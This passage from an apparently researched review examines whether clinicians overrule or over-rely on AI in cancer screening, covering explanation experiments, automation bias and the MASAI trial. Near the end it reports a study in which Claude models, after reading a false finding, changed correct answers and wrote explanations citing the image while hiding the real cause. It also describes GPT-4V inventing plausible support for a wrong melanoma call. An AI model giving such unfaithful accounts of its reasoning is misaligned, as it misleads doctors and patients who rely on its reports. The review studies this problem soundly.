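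The hospital and SoftServe kept the accuracy figures confidential, so the pilot provides no public evidence of how good the tool is. But they disclosed that its advice sometimes matched the specialists' even though the tool had got a fact wrong. It was also sometimes unclear how the tool had applied the guideline to reach its advice.

Under the follow-up guideline for adenomas, a common type of polyp that can become cancerous, a wrong fact can lead to the right advice because either of two features is enough to bring a patient back in three years. *Recommendations for Follow-Up After Colonoscopy and Polypectomy* (Gupta, Lieberman and colleagues, 2020) sets out the intervals, and *Colonoscopy Follow-up* (Ford, 2021) summarises them. A patient with one or two small adenomas of the ordinary tubular type should return in seven to ten years. A patient should return in three years if an adenoma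 measures at least 10 mm or has a villous structure, a growth pattern linked to higher risk.

Suppose the tool mistakes a villous adenoma for a tubular one in two patients, each of whom had a single adenoma.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| What the reports say | Villous, 12 mm | Villous, 6 mm |
| What the tool extracts | Tubular, 12 mm | Tubular, 6 mm |
| Correct advice | 3 years | 3 years |
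| The tool's advice | 3 years | 7 to 10 years |

The tool makes the same mistake for both patients. It does patient A no harm, because the size alone requires a return in three years, but it delays patient B's next colonoscopy by at least four years. A study that scored only the advice would mark patient A's case as correct, and would miss the fault if its sample contained no patient like B.

If the tool explained its answer here, for example by writing "three years, because of a 12 mm tubular adenoma", a doctor could compare the reason with the pathologist's report and see the mistake. SoftServe recommended attaching the passage each fact came from, so that a reviewer could check it immediately. It also suggested confidence scores, with uncertain cases going to a person. A mammogram has no text to quote, so a written reason for a box drawn on it is harder to verify.

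### Who decides what the correct advice is

Patient B's correct interval depends on the guideline. *Navigating the Terrain of Post‐Polypectomy Surveillance* compares four guidelines. The American and Asia-Pacific ones recommend another colonoscopy in three years after a small villous adenoma without more severe cell changes. Under the European and British ones, the patient returns to routine screening, just as after a small tubular adenoma. So under the British guideline, the tool's mistake would not change patient B's follow-up.

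Doctors' usual practice would be a poor substitute for a guideline. Idouchi, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Adherence to 2020 US Multi-Society Task Force Guidelines for Post-Polypectomy Surveillance*, found that 29% of 452 American patients had their first follow-up colonoscopy at the recommended time, while 58% had it early. An AI that followed the guideline perfectly would have recommended a different time for most of these patients.

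A later British study reported the kind of results that the Singapore pilot did not publish. In *Improving Postpolypectomy Surveillance Decisions Using an Automated Analysis*, Zecevic, De Martino and colleagues (2026) used a language model only to extract facts, then applied the British guideline to those facts with ordinary code. Doctors can therefore inspect both the facts and the rule behind each recommendation. In a test of 100 cases at one NHS trust, the model extracted the diagnosis correctly for 98.1% of specimens and the polyp size from the colonoscopy report for 93.5%. The final advice was correct in 96 of the 100 cases, and in 93 of 100 at a second trust.

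Those totals have the same weakness as agreement in breast screening, though to a lesser degree. At the first trust, 63 of the 100 patients needed no follow-up, so a tool that always recommended no follow-up would have scored 63%. Only nine needed a colonoscopy in three years. The tool identified all nine but also recommended a colonoscopy in three years for about three others.

Zecevic and colleagues also had a gastroenterologist review the full medical records of 127 patients. For 32 of them, different rules applied because of other findings or conditions, which the tool could not take into account because it read only two reports. A doctor who overruled it for one of these patients would have been using information the tool did not have, much as the Aberdeen readers did when they consulted earlier mammograms. Among the other 95 patients, the tool's advice matched the gastroenterologist's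 for 88, while the hospital's actual bookings matched it for 75.

### What a study needs to record

To find out whether doctors overrule accurate AI results, and why, a study needs to record at least the following:

- The doctor's own decision before the AI's result appears. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the doctor followed the AI or would have made the same decision anyway.
- Everything the doctor could see, including the operating point behind the flags and any earlier images. If the AI lacked some of this information, the study should say so.
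- The location of the AI's mark and of any cancer.
- The reason for overruling, written down at the time, as in Aberdeen.
- What later happened to the patients whose flags the doctors dismissed, which is still unknown for Stockholm and Aberdeen.
- The number of right and wrong results that doctors overruled, with AI and human results counted separately. Strasbourg's main table combines them, which hides the fact that all 13 dismissed cancers were AI flags.
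- For written advice, the facts and the rule behind it as well as the advice.

The study also needs enough cancers that only the AI flagged. In Stockholm, the panels recalled one woman with such a cancer for roughly every 2,900 screened, so a study of 10,000 women would probably include three or four. Researchers can include more by adding known cancers to the sample, as the Strasbourg team did, but readers who expect cancer in every third woman may dismiss flags less readily than they would in routine screening.

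## A breast-imaging experiment with increasing amounts of explanation

If doctors overrule correct AI results because they come without reasons, adding explanations should make doctors overrule them less often. *The impact of AI explanations on clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2025) reports an experiment in which 28 American clinicians diagnosed breast images with an AI that showed more information at each stage. Trust did not rise significantly at any stage, and accuracy was about seven percentage points lower at the two most detailed stages than when the AI gave only its result.

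The researchers blame the mental effort of processing the extra information. Their measurements only weakly support that idea, and the experiment's design does not rule out other causes.

### What the clinicians saw

The participants were 17 radiologists, five oncologists and six others, such as breast surgeons. About 65% had already used AI at work to help diagnose breast cancer. They did the experiment online and unsupervised, classifying each ultrasound image as healthy, benign or malignant. Everyone went through the same five stages in the same order, with ten images in each:

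- Control: the image alone, with no AI.
- Level 1: the AI's diagnosis, in a line such as "This image shows Benign Tumor!"
- Level 2: the diagnosis plus a percentage for each of the three categories.
- Level 3: all of that plus the estimated location of the tumour, if the AI had detected one.
- Level 4: the same again, but with separate high-confidence and low-confidence areas for the location.

The additions at levels 2 to 4 resemble the scores and outlines that the Stockholm panels saw. The AI never described what made a tumour suspicious, so the experiment tested scores and locations, not written reasons.

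In the control stage, the clinicians chose a diagnosis. In the other stages, they used sliders to rate how much they agreed with the AI's result and how much they trusted the AI. If their agreement was below neutral, they entered their own diagnosis, and if it was above neutral, the researchers counted the AI's diagnosis as theirs. The paper does not explain how the researchers scored exactly neutral ratings, which could matter because the average rating was close to the middle of the scale.

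### Results at each level

The table gives the average at level 1 and the change from that average at each later level. The p-value, in brackets, is the probability of a difference at least that large if the levels did not really differ. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05. The last two rows come from *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), a companion paper on the same experiment.

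| | Level 1: result only | Level 2: percentages | Level 3: location | Level 4: graded location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 73.6% | +0.5 points (0.835) | −7.3 points (0.005) | −6.8 points (0.009) |
| Trust | 3.03 | −0.05 (0.543) | +0.06 (0.465) | −0.15 (0.073) |
| Agreement with the AI | 3.22 | −0.05 (0.482) | +0.04 (0.640) | −0.15 (0.048) |
| Decision time | 0.26 | +0.05 (0.338) | +0.01 (0.869) | +0.14 (0.011) |
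| Perceived accuracy of the AI | 3.04 | −0.32 (0.011) | −0.04 (0.778) | −0.25 (0.048) |
| Ease of understanding | 3.18 | −0.29 (0.126) | −0.11 (0.566) | −0.46 (0.013) |
| Mental demand | 1.71 | −0.04 (0.822) | −0.18 (0.262) | −0.11 (0.501) |
| Stress | 1.07 | +0.21 (0.185) | +0.39 (0.015) | +0.21 (0.185) |

(The paper gives no unit for decision time. If it is minutes, the average rose from about 16 seconds at level 1 to 24 seconds at level 4.)

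The decline was uneven. Percentages alone made almost no difference to the clinicians' accuracy, although the clinicians thought the AI was less accurate when it showed them. Their accuracy was lowest at level 3, where they trusted and agreed with the AI slightly more than at any other level. At level 4, they took about 55% longer than at level 1, agreed with the AI slightly less and found its results harder to understand.

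AI without explanations may still have helped. The clinicians were significantly more accurate at every AI level than in the control stage, and they trusted the AI more than they had reported trusting such systems in a survey beforehand. In a third paper, *Clinician perspectives on trust and adoption of AI in breast cancer diagnosis*, Rezaeian, Ghorbanichemazkati and colleagues (2026) combined an experiment of the same design with interviews of 11 clinicians. They concluded that trust depends more on practical reliability than on transparency alone, which fits what the Swedish and Singaporean radiologists said they wanted.

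### Does mental load explain the drop?

A doctor has to read each extra number or outline, compare it with the image and reconcile it with their own impression. That takes time and attention away from the image. If the extra information rarely improves the doctor's answer, they may lose more than they gain. Asan makes this argument in Stevens Institute of Technology's *Studies Investigate How AI Can Aid Clinicians in Analyzing Medical Images* (2025), adding that the extra workload makes mistakes more likely.

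This is plausible, especially for screening readers who spend under half a minute on an examination. But the clinicians in the experiment did not report more mental demand when they saw explanations. Their average ratings were slightly lower at levels 2, 3 and 4 than at level 1, and none of the differences was significant. The companion paper's discussion describes demand as increasing at level 4, but it increased only relative to level 3, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale.

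The slower decisions at level 4 fit the mental-load account. Level 3 is harder to reconcile with it, because accuracy fell just as far while decision time barely changed and reported mental demand was at its lowest. The best evidence for the account is probably that stress rose significantly at level 3, but it rose less at level 4, where there was more to process. One rating after every ten images is a crude measure, and people may not notice how hard they are working.

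Studies of other medical tasks suggest that an explanation's effect depends on its form. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) found that explanations generally increase clinicians' trust but often add to their mental load. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, an experiment with 22 clinicians diagnosing lung disease, decision trees caused the least mental load and flowcharts the most, but the format did not significantly affect accuracy.

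An AI system can also reduce mental load. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) found that clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics reported a lower workload with an interpretable AI assistant than without one (p = 0.023). One clinician found its chart of risk trends much easier than reading tables of figures. Because the comparison was with no AI, the benefit may not have come from the explanations. Still, a chart is likely to save effort when it replaces a tedious task, whereas an outline added to an image gives doctors more to check, since they must examine the image anyway.

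### High and low confidence scores

In the companion paper, Rezaeian and colleagues regrouped the results by the AI's confidence. They called a result high-confidence if the AI gave its chosen category at least 90%, and low-confidence otherwise. They then compared both groups with level 1, where the clinicians saw no percentages.

When the AI's confidence score was low, the clinicians trusted the AI less (−0.16 points, p = 0.023), agreed with it less (−0.19, p = 0.005) and took about 50% longer (p = 0.009). This is sensible if low scores mark the results most likely to be wrong. High confidence had no significant effect on trust (+0.10, p = 0.169) or agreement (+0.11, p = 0.121), despite the statement in the paper's abstract that it "substantially increased trust".

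The abstract also reports that high scores led clinicians to rely on the AI too much, which reduced their accuracy. The figures behind this claim appear to contain a mistake. The paper lists a drop in accuracy of 1.5 points for high confidence (p = 0.020) and 8.7 points for low confidence (p = 0.675). These figures can all be correct only if the researchers measured the larger drop about 30 times less precisely than the smaller one, yet the two groups' results for trust, agreement and decision time are about equally precise.

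Swapping either the two p-values or the two drops would remove the discrepancy. If the p-values are swapped, the significant drop is the one at low AI confidence, and it no longer supports the claim about over-reliance. If the drops are swapped, the claim is still supported, and the drop is much bigger than reported. A significant drop at low confidence would be less surprising, since an AI tends to be less confident about difficult images, and clinicians would do worse on those anyway.

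### Order, images and chance

Because everyone saw the levels in the same order, the effects of the explanations can't be separated from the effects of time. By level 4, each clinician had diagnosed 40 images, and some may have been tired or bored. Practice, on the other hand, could account for part of the improvement between the control stage and level 1. Nicolson and colleagues noticed a similar problem in their fetal-age study, where some clinicians may have grown more confident simply because they were doing the task for the third time. Practice usually makes people faster, so unless the images were harder, the display is more likely to have caused the slower decisions at level 4 than the drop in accuracy.

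The choice of images is a bigger worry. With ten images per level, a drop of 7.3 points is less than one image per clinician. Rezaeian and colleagues do not describe how they assigned images to levels, whether the sets were equally difficult or how often the AI was right about each set. If all 28 clinicians saw the same ten images at level 3, and the AI was wrong about one more of them than at level 1, that could account for most of the drop. Assigning images to levels at random for each clinician would solve this problem, but recruiting more clinicians would not, because they would all see the same images. Randomising the order of the levels would also deal with fatigue and practice.

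Chance alone is less likely to explain the whole pattern. Eight of the table's 24 comparisons are significant, whereas about one would be by chance if nothing had changed. But no single result has a p-value below about 0.002, the threshold under a strict correction for 24 comparisons. The sample of 28 clinicians is small, although the 2025 survey found that such studies usually have fewer than 25.

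The images came from a flawed public collection of 780 ultrasound images from one hospital in Cairo, described in *Dataset of breast ultrasound images* (Al-Dhabyani, Gomaa and colleagues, 2019). In a *Letter to the Editor*, Pawłowska, Karwat and Żołek (2023) reported that 155 of the images were copies of others, 70 showed the armpit instead of the breast and at least 19 had doubtful labels. Some lesions appeared in both the benign and the malignant group, so a clinician could give the right diagnosis and have it marked wrong.

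The researchers trained their AI on the same collection and reported 81% accuracy. If copies of one image were in both the training and test sets, that figure is too high. Another 127 images contained measurement marks, which can show where the lesion is even without the AI.

### From a test with many cancers to screening

Of the 780 images, 210 (27%) showed cancer. If the experiment used a similar mix, each clinician saw two or three cancers in every ten images. In the Stockholm trial, by contrast, panels found about one cancer in every 100 cases that only the AI had flagged.

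Radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. The second reading was also an obvious test with no patients at stake, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But rarity probably made the radiologists more reluctant to call an ambiguous image suspicious.

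If the same reluctance extends to AI flags, explanations might matter more in screening than in this experiment, because readers would dismiss more correct flags that an explanation could persuade them to accept. Explanations might matter less, though, if readers have stopped expecting flags to be right.

The use of ultrasound also limits the comparison, because screening services mostly use it after recall. As in Strasbourg, the clinicians had no earlier images to compare.

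### Correct results that clinicians rejected

Rezaeian and colleagues do not report their results separately for correct and incorrect AI output. They give accuracy by true diagnosis (75% for healthy images and 68% for both benign and malignant ones), but this doesn't show how often clinicians rejected a correct result. The lower agreement at level 4 could therefore be an improvement or a harm.

The AI's overall accuracy, about 80% according to the companion paper, allows a rough estimate. If it was the same at every level, a clinician who accepted every result would have been right about 80% of the time. The clinicians were right 73.6% of the time at level 1 and 66.3% at level 3. So the AI was right and the clinician's recorded diagnosis was wrong for at least about 6 of every 100 images at level 1 and 14 at level 3. The clinicians presumably also corrected some of the AI's mistakes, which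 would make the real numbers higher.

On these assumptions, the clinicians lost more by overruling the AI than they gained, and showing them the tumour's location did not reduce the loss. This is some evidence against the hypothesis that they overruled the AI only because they lacked an explanation, at least one of this limited kind. It is also some evidence against over-reliance being the main problem, since relying on the AI completely would have given better results. Both points depend on how often the AI was right about the ten images at each level, which the researchers could calculate from their existing data.

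## Explanations attached to right and wrong AI advice

Several experiments elsewhere in medicine have reported results separately for correct and incorrect AI advice, which the experiment with 28 breast-imaging clinicians did not. In most of them, people accepted more of the AI's correct advice when it came with a fuller explanation. None clearly showed that explanations made doctors better at rejecting incorrect advice than the AI's answer alone did, and some people seem to have become worse at it.

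The distinction matters in screening because most of the flags that doctors dispute are false. The London panels were right to overrule the AI 2,307 times and wrong 93 times. If explanations had led them to accept one in ten flags of each kind, they would have recalled about 9 more women with cancer and 231 more without it. If explanations had led them to accept half of the 93 and none of the others, they would have recalled about 46 more women with cancer, with no new false alarms.

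### What deference costs

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a reader misses a cancer because the AI did not mark it. In a commission error, a reader gives up a correct judgement because the AI contradicts it.

Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, summarise a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the BI-RADS scale after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The experimenters deliberately made this rating wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the supposed AI rating was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

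These figures compare how the radiologists did with right and wrong AI ratings, so they don't show how they would have done without AI. Choosing the wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't always lead to a wrong recall decision, because a normal mammogram and one with a harmless finding have separate categories. Still, experience only partly protected the radiologists from being misled by wrong ratings.

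Radiologists here deferred to wrong ratings, while the London panels rejected correct flags. Both groups may have been responding to how often the AI was right. The planted ratings were right for 28 of the 40 mammograms, whereas about seven in eight of the women the London AI flagged did not have cancer.

Doctors seem to be misled by wrong advice even when they think it comes from an AI. In an earlier experiment that Roy and colleagues also describe, people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whether or not it had that label.

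### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested written explanations, which the breast-imaging experiment had not included. The participants were 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a collection of diagnostic puzzles. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in their own diagnosis.

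The correct answers ranged from cancer that had spread to the brain to a parasitic infection and manganese poisoning. This was a test of general radiology, not of cancer screening. The researchers assigned each radiologist at random to one of four groups:

- No AI (24 radiologists).
- A plain answer (24): one diagnosis from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, with little or no explanation.
- A list (30): five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification.
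- Step-by-step reasoning (23): one diagnosis, with an account of how the evidence led to it.

The group that saw step-by-step reasoning did best. Its accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of the group without AI, 7.2 points higher than with a plain answer and 9.7 points higher than with a list. (The paper's abstract prints these gains with a percent sign, but they are percentage points.)

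A gain of 7.2 points over 20 cases is about one and a half more correct diagnoses per radiologist. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2 points, so the true gain could be close to zero. After the researchers adjusted for differences in the radiologists' experience and skills, the advantage over the plain answer was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.081).

Some of the gain probably came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. With step-by-step reasoning it was right in 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 15 for the plain answer and 13 for the first diagnosis on the list. One extra correct answer could account for as much as four or five of the 7.2 points if nearly everyone accepted it and nobody in the plain-answer group solved that case unaided.

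Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways, with different results. In a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with a plain answer. But when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, accuracy was 94.0% with reasoning, 95.8% with a list and 89.6% with a plain answer, and reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this second check excludes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

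When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw a plain answer did so 25.0% to 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the short explanation was accurate. Those who saw a list of five options did so 63.3% to 80.0% of the time. The researchers suspect that doctors see the five options as a complete set and stop thinking of others.

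Spitzer and colleagues conclude that showing the model's reasoning helps doctors catch its mistakes, but it did so only when compared with showing a list, not a plain answer. Compared with a plain answer, reasoning may have helped doctors accept correct advice. When GPT-4 was right, the radiologists' diagnosis matched GPT-4's 90.8% to 94.0% of the time with reasoning and 81.2% to 90.1% with a plain answer.

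This modest improvement in appropriate reliance is some of the best evidence that missing explanations lead doctors to reject correct results. As in Strasbourg, though, a doctor's answer matching the AI's does not prove that the AI influenced the doctor.

It is also unclear whether the radiologists used the reasoning to check the AI's diagnoses. They agreed with correct diagnoses slightly more often when the step-by-step explanation contained errors (94.0%) than when it did not (90.8%). The two sets of cases were different, so this does not mean that bad reasoning is more persuasive. But if the radiologists had been checking each step, the errors would probably have led some of them to disagree.

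GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so the radiologists introduced more errors than they corrected when they departed from its advice. They rated its help about equally in every format, so a survey of which format they found most helpful would not have revealed the differences in accuracy.

### Boxes and heat maps on chest X-rays

In an earlier experiment from 2022, each of 220 American physicians diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Most were still in training, and 132 were radiologists. The advice was right for six of the X-rays. Some physicians, chosen at random, saw a labelled box around the area that supposedly supported the AI's diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the condition it suggested. Cancer was not the correct diagnosis for any of the eight patients.

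When the advice was right, physicians who saw a box were correct 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw a typical example. When the advice was wrong, physicians were correct only 23.6% of the time with a box and 26.1% with an example, a difference that chance could easily explain. Those who saw a box also took less time, about 19 seconds per case instead of 23.

Physicians who saw boxes accepted the AI's advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as reliance without verification, but the boxes may also have made the advice easier to verify. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

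When the AI's advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists only if the AI reported low confidence, and helped the other physicians only if it reported high confidence. The experiment tested many combinations, so this pattern needs to be replicated before anyone designs a display around it.

Heat maps should, in principle, let doctors notice when an AI is relying on the wrong part of an image. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment led by Sarah Jabbour that tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read case histories and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time.

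The researchers built some models to be reasonably accurate and others to be biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat map left the lungs largely uncoloured and highlighted the patient's bones, because low bone density is a sign of age.

The accurate models raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. Heat maps may have helped slightly in both cases, but the roughly two-point difference with the biased models could easily have been due to chance.

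Clinicians could see accurately which parts of an image a model had used and still accept its wrong diagnosis. To spot the error, they had to notice that the coloured area was outside the lungs, infer that the model was using the bones as a proxy for age, and conclude that the diagnosis was worthless. A sentence such as "pneumonia likely because the patient is over 80" would have been much easier to reject. Radiologists might also have done better than these participants, who were not imaging specialists.

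### Skin images: lay people, family doctors and dermatologists

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), Xu, Hu and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere compared four ways of displaying AI predictions about skin photographs. Each participant saw a prediction with a confidence value, either alone or with a heat map, a set of similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images.

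In the part of the study about cancer, 623 lay people judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12 photographs each person saw. A correct prediction raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on its own and by 13.4 points with a written explanation. A wrong prediction lowered it by 14.6 points on its own and by 21.1 points with a written explanation. With heat maps and similar images, the gain and the loss were both larger than with no explanation but smaller than with a written one.

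In the other part, 153 primary care physicians had to name the condition in each photograph. Only one of the four conditions the study focused on, a lymphoma of the skin, is a cancer. The physicians' accuracy held up when the AI was wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, attributes this to their expertise. But the task was very hard. Without AI, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers for wrong advice to change.

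*When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (DHInsights, 2026) reports that the AI raised the physicians' accuracy by 25.8 points when it gave only a prediction and by 17.7 points when it added a written explanation. The difference was not significant, so the safer conclusion is that written explanations did not noticeably help, although Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes the result as clinicians doing best without explanations. DHInsights also reports that written explanations made the physicians' confidence better match whether they were right.

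The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, who were more likely than the physicians to defer to wrong advice. Even experienced physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, especially if it came with a written explanation, according to Columbia DBMI. The London pairs looked at each mammogram before they saw the AI's boxes. That order may have protected them from automation bias, but it may also have made them harder to persuade when the AI was right.

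The study included no group of dermatologists, but two melanoma experiments tested them. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) with a plain AI result and 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The AI in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* pointed out features that dermatologists look for. Its explanations made the 116 participants more confident and more trusting, but no more accurate. Together, the two experiments suggest that specialists gain little or no accuracy from such explanations, and that trust is a poor measure of whether the explanations succeed.

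### Citations that seem to support the answer

A language model can also cite medical literature to support its answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians working in dermatology multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, some of them cancers. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

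The physicians had first answered alone, so the researchers could identify the decisions where the advice could make a difference. When a physician had been wrong and the AI was right, the physician switched to the AI's answer 76.9% of the time if at least one source seemed to support that answer, and 34.0% of the time if none did. When the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician abandoned the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases where the AI's answer had apparent support and in 2 of 25 where it did not.

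Paying attention to the sources was generally sensible. The AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting source, and 65.8% of the time otherwise. The problem was the minority of cases where a source seemed to support a wrong answer.

However, the experiment did not vary the sources at random. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it, so seeing support may have been partly a result of being persuaded rather than the cause. The numbers for wrong advice are also small.

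### The results side by side

In every row except the last, the figure for the fuller or more persuasive explanation comes first. The last row gives figures for inexperienced and very experienced radiologists.

| Study | Comparison | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Cancer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | Step-by-step reasoning or a plain answer | Matched the AI: 91–94% or 81–90% | Matched the AI: 30% or 25–31% | A minority of cases |
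| Chest X-ray experiment | Box or typical example | Correct: 92.8% or 85.3% | Correct: 23.6% or 26.1% | No |
| University of Michigan | Heat map or none | Accuracy: +4.4 or +2.9 points | Accuracy: −9.1 or −11.3 points | No |
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | Written explanation or bare prediction | Accuracy: +13.4 or +8.6 points | Accuracy: −21.1 or −14.6 points | Yes, melanoma |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | Written explanation or bare prediction | +17.7 or +25.8 points, right and wrong advice combined | Accuracy held steady | Mostly not |
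| Chanda and colleagues | Source seemed supportive or did not | Corrected own mistake: 76.9% or 34.0% | Gave up own correct answer: 65% or 8% | Some questions |
| Dratsch and colleagues | None | Correct: 79.7% and 82.3% | Correct: 19.8% and 45.5% | Yes, breast |

None of these experiments varied the explanation while specialists read cancer-screening images. The mammogram experiment is closest to screening, but it compared right and wrong ratings, not ratings with and without explanations. The cancer experiment with the clearest effect of explanations tested lay people.

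In most of these experiments, the AI was also right much more often than a screening AI is when it flags someone. GPT-4's plain answers were right for 75% of the radiology cases, and the melanoma predictions were right for 83% of the photographs. In London, about one in eight flagged women had cancer.

In the melanoma results, adding a written explanation to the AI's prediction increased the benefit of correct advice by 4.8 points and the harm of wrong advice by 6.5 points. The explanation therefore improved average accuracy only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5)). Radiologists would not react exactly as lay people did, and a missed cancer is worse than a needless recall. But the smaller the share of AI flags that are correct, the more an explanation has to increase reliance on correct flags relative to wrong ones to be useful.

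### Why a plausible explanation may not be the real one

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to the person reading it, and faithful if it correctly describes what led the AI to its result. A doctor can judge plausibility by looking at the image, but usually has no way to judge faithfulness.

In the skin study, one neural network made the prediction, and GPT-4V then wrote a justification for it without access to the network's reasons. In one case, the network misclassified an unusual but benign mole as a melanoma, and GPT-4V supported that diagnosis by describing the mole's uneven shape, colour and border as signs of melanoma. The text sounded reasonable because these features were at least partly visible.

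In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists drew the explanation boxes that were attributed to a fictional AI. The results show how doctors respond to good-looking explanations, but they don't show whether a real system could produce them.

A model's explanation of its own answer can also misrepresent how it reached that answer. Roy and colleagues gave four of Anthropic's Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. After a model answered, the researchers gave it a false finding and asked again. When a model abandoned a correct answer, its new explanation almost never mentioned the conflict and usually cited the image as the basis for the new answer.

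The strongest of the four models first described both halves of the diaphragm as normally domed. After reading a false claim attributed to a radiologist, it looked at the same image and described the dome as lost. A doctor who saw only the second explanation would have taken it for a careful reading. The pilot was small, and another AI model classified the explanations, but a few such cases are enough to show that a detailed description of an image can hide the real reason for an answer.

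The kind of step-by-step reasoning Spitzer and colleagues tested comes before the final answer, so it can influence that answer, but it may leave out some of what else did. They acknowledge that unfaithful explanations would be of little use for checking a model's reasoning.

Heat maps are calculated from the model itself but can mislead. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review, warns that some kinds change substantially after small alterations to an image, while others highlight broad regions instead of precise structures. Developers can test an explanation by changing the feature it names and rerunning the model. If the AI flagged a mass because of its spiky edge, smoothing the edge should lower the score.

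Faithful explanations are useful to people who have time to study a model across many patients. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Closer inspection showed that a priest's visit was one of its strong predictors, so its forecasts could go wrong if visiting habits changed. A reader with 25 seconds for a mammogram is much less able to discover such a problem.

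Even with more time, the errors doctors can catch depend on what the display shows. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, one type of explanation let radiologists verify individual lesions, and their confidence fell when this exposed an error. But it didn't let them check how the AI had arrived at the overall stage of the cancer.

An unfaithful explanation can still help with a particular patient. If a note points out a faint distortion in the breast, the doctor can look for it on the mammogram, whether or not the AI used it. But finding the distortion is not evidence that the AI reasons well. A language model asked to justify a false alarm can often find something in healthy tissue to call suspicious.

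## The Swedish and German studies: AI results built into the workflow

In two large studies, radiologists found more breast cancers with AI, even though it gave them no reasons for its results. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers than ordinary double reading. In PRAIM, a German study that did not assign women at random, AI-supported screening found about 18% more. As in Stockholm, the radiologists saw marks on the images, but they saw them while doing their own reading. In Stockholm, radiologists saw the marks later, on a panel reviewing images that the AI had flagged and two colleagues had not.

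### How MASAI used the AI's score

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) covered 105,915 women at four Swedish sites in 2021 and 2022. About half had standard double reading without AI. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe what happened to the other half:

- Transpara, the product in the German third-reader study, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
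- One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9. Two read those that scored 10, and the second could see the first one's assessment.
- The radiologist knew the score from the start but first read the images without any marks. For scores of 8 to 10, they then switched on marks around suspicious areas, each with its own score from 1 to 98. Lower-scoring examinations had no marks.
- The radiologist recorded a normal result or a recall, or referred a difficult case to a consensus discussion.
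- The top 1% of scores carried the label 10H. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

The score was also meant to influence how radiologists read. Lång and colleagues expected them to recall fewer healthy women if they knew cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer cancers if they knew it was more likely. The table shows how much the risk varied among the first 39,690 women with a score. The third row comes from subtracting the 10H group from all women who scored 10.

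| AI score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
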